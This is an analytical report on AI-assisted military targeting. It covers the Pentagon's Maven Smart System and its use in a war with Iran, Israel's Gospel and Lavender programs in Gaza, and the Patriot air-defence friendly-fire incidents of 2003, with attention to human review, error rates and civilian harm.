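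Cukor also wanted to connect intelligence more closely with the units that shoot. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the 18th Airborne Corps, an American army headquarters that deploys at short notice, did this. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps in 2020, wanted it to be the army's first "AI-enabled Corps", as C4ISRNet later reported. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers and programmers practised every step from finding a target to firing live rounds at it, and the labelling software grew into the Maven Smart System. This caused friction with intelligence officials, who had planned to spend the money on analysis.

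A five-year contract in May 2024 extended Maven to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026, every combatant command had it (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said there were about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the latest growth to the war with Iran, but the number of users had grown about two and a half times in the eight months before January and only doubled in the eight months after, so the war can't explain much of that growth.

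Maven's formal status lagged behind its use. Palantir said in 2024 that Maven had become a programme of record the year before, when it moved to the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency (DefenseScoop (2026)). A programme of record has an approved place in the budget, so its managers don't have to find spare money every year. But only part of the project had moved, and Probasco found that the version the soldiers were using still had no guaranteed long-term funding. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the United States went to war using Maven, deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System itself a programme of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) treats that deadline as ambitious, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met it.

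### One target, step by step

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a road. CSIS and Probasco describe roughly the following sequence.

| Step | What happens | Machine or person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Image-recognition software finds the vehicle and draws a labelled yellow box around it | Machine |
| Confirmation | An analyst compares the box with other intelligence and accepts or rejects the label | Person |
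| Matching | A program ranks the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike; an operator picks one | Machine proposes, person chooses |
| Approval | The software forwards the request; a commander decides whether the target is lawful and worth striking | Person |
| Strike | An operator sends the order through Maven and a crew fires | Person, with the machine passing on the order |
| Assessment | New images appear on the same screen; an analyst judges the damage and stores the result | Mostly person |

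Maven used in this way has a human in the loop. The main change is that all six steps happen in one program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work had needed "about eight or nine systems", with people copying detections from one to the next. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The counts vary, but copying coordinates by hand between even six programs is slow and prone to typing errors.

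Only part of confirmation is as quick and straightforward as CSIS describes. An analyst can see in a few seconds that a yellow box contains a launcher, or a long building with a flat roof. Finding out what people use the building for takes more time and other sources, and the label on the box does not help. A commander who sees that an analyst has "confirmed" a target may not know whether the analyst identified only the object or also its use.

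### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measurement of Maven's effect comes from Probasco's study. Using the system, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many officers regard as the most efficient in US history. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise to explain how the army had built the software. Their study doesn't give the test results or define "performance". It also compares a corps attacking practice targets with a cell fighting a war in Iraq. The 20 people presumably don't include the engineers and satellite operators whose work supplies the information on the screen. So the study is good evidence that a small team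 can run the process, but it doesn't show that one person with Maven does the work of a hundred.

It also gives no accuracy rates. Soldiers noticed that a recognition program was getting worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. In other cases they switched programs off. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that people in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Those figures are nearly three years old, and the software has surely improved. CSIS writes that performance has risen dramatically, but gives no new rates for particular objects or weather.

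The newer figures mostly concern speed. An unnamed official at the imagery agency told the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Maven CSIS cites, that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. It isn't clear how anyone measured this. Cukor gave a more useful explanation in March 2026, saying that before Maven, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same analysts could do about 33 times as much analysis, even without image recognition. Much of Maven's advantage may therefore come from connecting databases, which is probably more reliable than AI.

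### The war with Iran

The war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley said in a court statement, reported by C4ISRNet (2026), that the total was over 2,000 after four days. Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days.

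These totals imply an average of around 325 targets a day from the second day on, about a third of the first day's rate. The first day was probably exceptional because planners had months to prepare target lists and move aircraft and missiles into range, so its rate is weak evidence of how fast Maven can find new targets. The later rate is a better guide, though it also depends on how many aircraft could fly. None of the published figures separates the targets Maven found from those planners already had on file.

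Language models had some part in this, but officials have described it only vaguely. According to CSIS, the models in Maven can answer an analyst's questions in ordinary language, search uploaded documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. CSIS relies partly on Palantir's demonstrations and unpublished documentation, which describe what the tools can do and not necessarily how officers used them during the war.

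Even which model they were using is unclear. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language features up to then, and press reports described its use in Iran. In the June statement, Stanley instead credited Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, with greatly improving efficiency during the first four days. However, the government filed that statement to help defeat a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so Stanley had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, had also said that spring that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Both models may have been used in different parts of the system. The Pentagon has since been replacing Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic about limits on its use.

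eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* points out that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself. Stanley said that Maven's users process up to six million pages of text a day on the top-secret network. Some of that text is unrelated to bombing, because the tasks include recruitment and checking whether units are ready to deploy. But nobody can read that much, so officers must be relying heavily on summaries. An analyst can see when a yellow box is around the wrong vehicle, but nothing on the screen shows when a summary has left out a warning on page 40 of a report.

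### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including more than 120 children. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, puts the toll at at least 175 and describes the cause as a "targeting error" by the US military.

Amnesty's evidence indicates that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in a neighbouring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. If so, the weapon that hit the school probably went where its planners had aimed it, and the error would lie in finding, identifying or approving the target, which are steps that Maven supports.

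A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) says the mission rejected the idea that the school was hit by accident during the attack on the compound, and found that American forces had meant to strike the building. That doesn't necessarily mean they knew it was a school. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need to convict. The findings cover this strike and one on a sports centre in Lamerd, which together killed at least 178 civilians, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026).

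None of this shows what part Maven played. The error could have come from an old database entry, a wrong label, or an analyst who missed the signs of a school. A standard intelligence review should help show which, but leaders had still not ordered one in July, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The investigation had sat with a military command for months.

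A Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). That may be right, but armed forces made such mistakes long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. Software like Maven could have caught that error by checking the coordinates against a current list of embassies, but it could also have sent the wrong coordinates to a bomber much faster.

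### Why software spreads faster, and what slows it down

Access to software can grow quickly. In August 2025 the US Marine Corps gave a few dozen units access to Maven and training, but only over the military's secret-level network. On 1 October 2026 a new licence opened the system to every command, including the reserves, on any suitable network (Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A drone programme could not expand this quickly, because a factory has to make each drone. The Replicator drone programme had delivered only hundreds of systems after nearly two years.

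Software is also easier to change. The 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise that quickly showed whether an update worked. Company engineers sat next to the soldiers, taught them the system and wrote down their complaints. The contractor running the project could bring in a new firm quickly, drop one that did badly, or give two the same task and compare the results. At least 21 companies took part, some of them at a loss. This was slower than the week it takes to train Ukraine's acoustic network to recognize a new drone, but much faster than the months or years the Pentagon typically takes.

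Maven was first used eight months after the project started, far sooner than the twelve years or more that major American programmes average, but its spread through the forces took nearly as long as that average. The contract for thousands of users came about seven years after the start, and Maven took more than nine years to reach 100,000 users.

Some of that time went into data work, because many sensors use their own formats and someone has to write software to translate each one. Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and now uses more. Getting permission to use data can be harder than translating it. CSIS cites an April 2025 GAO report that found restrictive data rules, duplicated work between the services, and little awareness of the results of other people's experiments.

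Security approval limits which programs can run. Michael said that installing a language model on classified systems takes a lot of work and "is not just putting your software on a public cloud". This makes it harder to replace a model that performs badly or whose maker falls out with the government. Secure computers are also scarce. Mazol told Harper's audience at a conference in September that the Pentagon can't train a model on secret data in a commercial data centre. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones, and also wants computers in containers near the front. The containers would matter most if an enemy cut long-distance links, because a headquarters without its network gets no fresh data for its map.

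The last delay is training. About 5,500 Marines, roughly 3 percent of the active force, used Maven in the month before a training summit in August 2026. Everyone else can now get an account, but the Marine Corps had yet to publish a separate implementation plan and was encouraging each command to appoint someone to lead the work. Maven isn't fielded until the people with accounts can tell a good detection from a bad one. The soldiers who switched off failing programs in the Scarlet Dragon exercises learned to do so by practicing repeatedly alongside the developers. A National Guard unit that gets Maven by licence may have neither that practice nor developers on hand.

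### Better information, or more decisions than people can check

CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The argument for this is fairly strong. Analysts who no longer spend the day moving data between programs have more time to think about the target. A commander who sees friendly troops and civilian areas on the same map as the target is less likely to forget about them. Software may also detect an ambulance that a person would miss when tired from hours of watching drone video.

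Critics object that the forces may use the saved time to strike more targets instead of checking each one better. Probasco reports that army leaders want units to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or less if two people had to check each target. That is enough time to confirm a tank in an open field, but not to find out whether a building has become a school. People working at that pace are also more prone to automation bias. Critics of Israel's targeting software in Gaza make a similar complaint.

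More strikes also mean more mistakes unless the error rate falls. Suppose one approved target in 100 is wrong. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit about one wrong place a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit about ten. To keep mistakes at one a day, the faster force would need checks good enough to cut the error rate to one in 1,000.

Neither side can prove its case from the published numbers. The Pentagon may have had hundreds of people checking the first 1,000 targets in Iran over several months, which would have given each target plenty of attention. But officials choose to publicise the numbers of targets struck, pages processed and people using the system, and Kurilla judged the corps's progress by how efficiently it found and struck targets. An organisation that measures itself this way will tend to use the time it saves to carry out more strikes.

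Better measures would be fairly easy to collect because requests and approvals already pass through Maven. The system could record how long an analyst looked at each target, how often a commander rejected one, and how many strikes later proved mistaken. If commanders rejected fewer targets as the pace rose, that would be a good reason to slow down.

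## Israel's targeting software in Gaza

Israel has used two targeting programs in Gaza that, like Maven, combine surveillance data and show people possible targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings, and Lavender helps pick out individuals. The army's rules require an analyst to examine every target and a commander to approve every strike. But Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists that early in the war, checking a suspected junior militant took about 20 seconds. The army denies that it worked this way.

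The war began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, according to *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). That total covers the whole war, but most public evidence about the software concerns the war's first weeks.

### The Gospel and the supply of targets

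In 2019 the army created a unit of several hundred people to produce targets with the help of AI. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* lists the unit's sources as drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data, open sources and the movements of individuals and large groups. The Gospel, an AI system, combines this material and recommends a site to strike, reportedly with an estimate of how many civilians would die. An analyst then decides whether to pass the recommendation on, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

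The army first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the system produced 100 targets a day that year, whereas the army had sometimes found only 50 in a year. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with its Hebrew partner Local Call, quotes Kochavi and seven current or former members of Israeli intelligence. His figure of 50 must come from a quiet year, because the army struck more than 5,000 targets in 51 days in 2014. But intelligence sources said that the air force ran out of targets with military value after three weeks of that war.

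In 2023 the army attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. At Kochavi's rate of 100 a day, the Gospel would have supplied only 3,500 of them. The others must have come from older lists, faster software, ordinary intelligence work or broader criteria for what to bomb. The criteria clearly mattered, because the army classed half of the 2,687 targets it hit in the first five days as "power targets", a category that includes high-rises, banks and universities. An air force can find high-rises without AI. +972's sources said the main purpose of striking power targets was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.

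### How Lavender scores people

Much less is official about Lavender. The fullest description comes from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, a second investigation by +972 and Local Call, based on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find targets. In their account it works like this:

1. The army gives the program data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
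2. The program looks for characteristics that these people share.
3. It gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.
4. Officers choose a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets.

The data come from mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million people. In Netzpolitik.org's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, drawing partly on earlier press investigations, says they include phone locations, call records, video, payments and family ties. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, says a person's score in such a system might rise for reasons such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. The book does not name Lavender.

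Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. The program starts with some confirmed militants and a large population whose status is unconfirmed, so it measures how closely a person resembles a militant. A police officer who often phones Hamas members for work may closely resemble one. According to one of Abraham's sources, the training data included civil defence workers, which would have taught the program to look for people like them.

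Phones caused another problem because they can change hands. A score based on who used a phone in September may be wrong about the brother who carries it in November. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### The officers' account and the army's reply

Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. At first the army used it only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, and that one decision took the system from limited to mass use.

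Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. The officers said the army preferred to attack people there because they were easier to locate. For junior militants, the army used unguided bombs, which are cheaper and often destroyed the whole house.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) call the main allegations "completely false". *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, updated October 2026) says the two programs help analysts find relevant information and do not choose targets.

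| Question | The officers in Abraham's report | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender produce? | Scores, and at its peak 37,000 potential targets | A cross-referenced database; no list of people whom the army may attack |
| Who checks a target? | For junior militants, one person, for about 20 seconds, to confirm that the target is male | An analyst examines the intelligence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the target |
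| How much civilian harm is allowed? | For a time, up to 15 or 20 deaths per junior militant; more than 100 for some commanders | A separate assessment for each strike, and no strike if the expected harm is excessive |
| How does the army estimate that harm? | It takes the pre-war residents of a house and subtracts the share of the neighbourhood thought to have fled | It uses all reasonably available information |
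| Who makes the final decision? | People, within standing permissions | An operational commander |

The IDF also told The Guardian that it has no AI for predicting whether someone is a terrorist and that most of its bombs are precision-guided. It rejected any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and blamed Hamas for placing fighters and equipment among civilians. Abraham's sources partly agreed about Hamas, but said the army routinely bombed suspected militants in homes where no military activity was taking place.

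Some of the disagreement may exist because the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did, since a unit could skip an independent examination that the army requires. But the two sides can't both be right about whether the army set limits on civilian casualties in advance for a whole class of targets.

The denial about prediction is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom Abraham identifies as "Col. Yoav". The colonel described software that ranked people by their likeness to known militants, with officers setting the threshold, and said the army had used it in 2021 to find Hamas missile commanders. The colonel also stressed that people make the final decision. The software may not have been Lavender, since the officers said the army developed Lavender for the current war.

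The officers' accounts differ on timing. One, called E., said that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If so, much of it took place before the army approved Lavender's lists. Another source said that the tracking programs did not cover everyone on the list until some weeks into the war. The number of deaths Lavender contributed to depends partly on which account is right, and the public evidence doesn't settle that.

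### What 10 percent and 20 seconds would mean

If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. This is an illustration, not a death count, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list and the list kept changing.

The 10 percent figure is uncertain. Abraham says only that the test covered "several hundred" names. If it covered 300, chance alone could put the true rate between about 7 and 13 percent, or 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. The test also applied only to the threshold officers were using that day. A senior officer called B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and that Lavender then started to list police and civil defence workers.

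Hamas's estimated size is another reason to suspect a higher error rate at the peak. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names were right, Lavender had correctly identified 33,300 militants. Islamic Jihad could account for some of the excess, but the program would still have had to find a very large share of all the militants in Gaza. Either Israel's estimate was low, or more than a tenth of the names were wrong when the list was longest.

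The time needed for review is simpler to work out:

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | 20 analysts working 10 hours a day | 200 analysts working 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 206 hours | About 1 day | About 1 hour each |
| 10 minutes | About 6,167 hours | About 31 days | About 3 days |

One officer defended the quick checks by saying that junior militants did not justify the manpower. But a unit with hundreds of people could have spent ten minutes on every name, instead of 20 seconds, and finished within a week if the army had assigned them to that job. A shortage of analysts therefore doesn't explain the 20-second checks very well, though even ten minutes may be too little to find out who is using a phone.

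### Approving every strike without judging it

Even in the officers' account, people approved the strikes, so the system had a human in the loop. But B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Approval is a safeguard only if the person giving it can notice a mistake and refuse.

The check that a target was male could only catch women listed by mistake. B. said that most of Lavender's errors came from a militant giving a phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would miss nearly all of these errors, because nobody can tell from a voice whether someone belongs to an armed group.

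Automation bias only partly explains this, because it describes people who are supposed to check and do it badly. These officers said their superiors had told them they didn't need to check, so better training or a clearer screen would not have helped much. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarian power, similarly criticises Lavender for letting operators defer to it.

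The Israeli army's goal for the Gospel was a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and a person's identification, according to a November 2023 army press release quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*. The army may simply have wanted accurate software, but perfect agreement would not show whether the software was always right or the analysts had stopped disagreeing with it.

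B. offered a serious defence of relying on the score, arguing that a statistical system is more trustworthy than a soldier who lost a friend two days earlier. That may be true of identifying militants, but B. also called the mood after 7 October "vindictive" and the rules very lenient. People in that mood were setting the thresholds and the civilian limits, so even if the software took emotion out of scoring a person, it could not take it out of decisions about how to use the score.

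Ben Daniel objects more broadly that the law of war is applied to attacks one at a time, and so reveals little about the combined result of thousands. Even careful approval of each strike would not answer this objection, because an officer who spends an hour reviewing a strike on one house still has no reason to ask how many families the army has killed that week. Someone higher up has to ask that and be able to stop the bombing.

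### What the software did and what people ordered

Before this war, the army generally bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer had to build a file on each one. After 7 October it decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever their rank. Carrying out that order required tens of thousands of names, too many for the army's analysts to produce without the Lavender software. Under the old rules, most of the names Lavender produced would have remained leads for intelligence staff.

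The civilian limits probably mattered more than the error rate. In 100 strikes on suspected junior militants in their homes, a 10 percent error rate would mean that ten were aimed at the wrong person. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would allow up to 1,500 civilian deaths, even if Lavender had identified all 100 targets correctly. The actual number would depend on who was at home. B. said that commanders cut the limit to five after a week, which made attacks much harder, and later raised it again.

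There was also pressure from above to strike more targets. Ben Daniel cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. Told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets." Lower in the hierarchy, one of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to the tracking system without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen.

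Ben Daniel concludes that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. This is plausible for the strikes on junior militants at home, but too strong for the bombing as a whole, because many early targets were large buildings. *From Democracies to Autocracies* divides the blame more evenly among Lavender's error rate, its connection to other military systems and loose definitions of a target.

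Some harm came from not confirming a target's location just before a strike. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m., so the tracking software may have been right at that time. But nobody checked again before the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the target had moved out with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

Legal criticism has grown since 2024. Human Rights Watch says in *Gaza* that no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine-learning recommendation. Rehak and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock argued in a June 2026 paper, *Automating civilian harm*, that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. The IDF says its rules already forbid relying on either program alone, so the legal dispute depends heavily on the disputed facts.

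### Which records would settle the dispute

*‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a new film, presents testimony from people involved in the killing of civilians. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to NAZA Documentary, a website about the film, it includes 24 intelligence officers. The 2024 investigation had six, and the larger number makes it less likely that the accounts were invented. But Abraham also reported that investigation, so the film is not a fully independent check on it.

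RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but says that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems. Court investigators or an independent inquiry would not need all of the code. The most useful records would be:

- the time each analyst spent on a target, what intelligence they opened, and how often they rejected a name;
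- Lavender's threshold on each day of the war, with the length of the resulting list;
- the results of the test that found 90 percent accuracy, including how the testers decided who belonged to Hamas;
- the orders that set civilian limits, with their dates;
- the list of strikes, matched to the person each one was meant to kill.

The army's account would look much stronger if the logs recorded analysts regularly opening other intelligence and rejecting names. Thousands of 20-second approvals with almost no rejections would support the officers' account.

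Even complete records might not show how many of the dead were militants. Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets. Investigators would have to match the addresses against Gaza's lists of the dead and what surviving relatives and neighbours remember, but some families have no survivors.

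## Air defence under human supervision: Patriot in 2003 and drone interceptors now

The Israeli army could have given its analysts more than 20 seconds to check a name, but an air defence crew often has to decide before a missile arrives. Armed forces therefore accepted weapons with a human on the loop in air defence long before they seriously considered them elsewhere, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes an exception for supervised defences of this kind. The US Army's Patriot missile system is the best-documented example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Ukraine is now automating the interception of drones, and one person may have to supervise far more launches than a Patriot crew did.

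### Why missile defence came first

A ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometres is in the air for about four minutes. The radar can follow it for only part of that time, and the defenders have to launch well before it lands. Before they launch, a person or a computer has to calculate where the missile will come down, decide whether to defend that place, and choose a launcher and a moment to fire. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, is generally sceptical about automating it, but in *Patriot Wars* considers this work too complex and too fast for direct human participation.

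An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had a simpler job, because no friendly aircraft fly that high and a few mistaken launches would hardly have mattered in a nuclear war. Patriot covers the lower sky, which airliners and friendly jets also use. The army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

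That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, computers directed Patriot's fire early in the air war without any decision by soldiers. Batteries began reacting to false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on the area. The false targets were caused by stray signals from radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars. The army changed the software and hung makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars, and Patriot units switched to manual mode.

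Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. None of the aircraft was lost, and the army came home trusting the automatic mode too much. Hawley wrote a paper warning about this in 1992, but couldn't persuade the people who ran the system or its training. After the 2003 shootdowns, an army investigator said the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

### What the crew sees and can stop

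A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where operators watch symbols on a screen. Each symbol represents a track, an object the radar is following. The computer can label a track based on its speed, flight path, radio emissions and reply to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal. The signal is a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The operators can't see the aircraft, so they have only the label and the data behind it.

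Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe four settings:

| Setting | What the machine does | What the crew does | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and follows objects | Labels each one friend, unknown or hostile | The object has no label |
| Automatic identification | Also labels them | Can check the label | The label stands |
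| Semi-automatic engagement | Ranks the threats and proposes targets | Orders each launch | Nothing launches |
| Automatic engagement | Selects targets and fires | Can halt an engagement | The missile launches |

Semi-automatic engagement keeps a human in the loop, while automatic engagement puts the human on the loop. In either mode, an operator has only seconds to abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main criticism is that the crew can switch the automatic mode on or off but has few ways to influence the computer's decisions while it is on.

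The US Navy's Aegis system has similar settings, but its crews use them differently. They can limit automatic IFF checks to a chosen area and automatic fire to threats that meet set criteria. Several sailors usually help identify an aircraft, even with the automatic functions on. The army's 2002 guidance, by contrast, made automatic engagement the default for Patriot.

### Three incidents in eleven days

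Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a nearby Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected it. The battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), and they fired. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

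The next day a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, US Central Command said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot unit, as saying that the screens sometimes showed incoming missiles when there were none.

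By then commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not launch anything. On 2 April a ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later traced to radar interference. The officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. By Hawley's account, it had switched on its own seeker near the point where the missile should have been and found the aircraft instead.

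Central Command's investigation found instead that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If Hawley is right, they were looking at a missile that didn't exist, and better identification of the jet would not have helped much. On either account, several people made the same mistake, so having more of them watching added little protection.

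It is less clear which mode the battery that hit the Tornado was in. Hawley blames the automatic mode for both shootdowns. But the British inquiry says the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The inquiry's phrase "autonomous operation" doesn't settle this, because it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. A human probably approved the shot at the Tornado.

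### Why the crews got it wrong

The Tornado's descent fitted the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which covered such missiles from all over the world. The manufacturer or the army could have narrowed the definition, and the British inquiry thought it should have matched what Iraq actually had. The Patriot crew had trained on the same general threats and had little practice in recognising false alarms.

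IFF failed on both the aircraft and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have shown a warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted system "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it.

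The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew spoke to headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. With a fuller picture of the airspace, they would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The inquiry also criticised the air planners. The Tornado followed the published route home, but nobody had considered the Patriots' positions when writing it.

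Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer was likely to change the label as the aircraft's path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the target really is a missile, and a crew that had learned to trust the label had no obvious reason to take that risk.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence and blamed the transponder. The British explanation is more convincing, because transponders break and a safe system has to cope with that. Here the other safeguards were either missing or also indicated a threat.

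The shortage of real targets made these problems worse. Patriots carried out only 11 engagements in the whole war, and two of them, nearly one in five, shot down coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks, whereas this war involved few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

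### What changed afterwards

The fastest fix came within days of the F/A-18 incident, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. This prevented further mistakes, but it also made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

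The rules for firing had changed within days, but the equipment changed much more slowly. The British recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors, better links between air defence systems and more operator control over Patriot, which meant new software, displays and training. It expected Patriot to gradually become a new American and European system by about 2015, but the United States later left that programme and still relies on Patriot.

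The army accepted that the computer could be wrong. It added checks before a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the computer's labels. But by Hawley's account it did not make the training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script. Hawley is a critic with a long-standing argument to defend, but he observed the tests himself.

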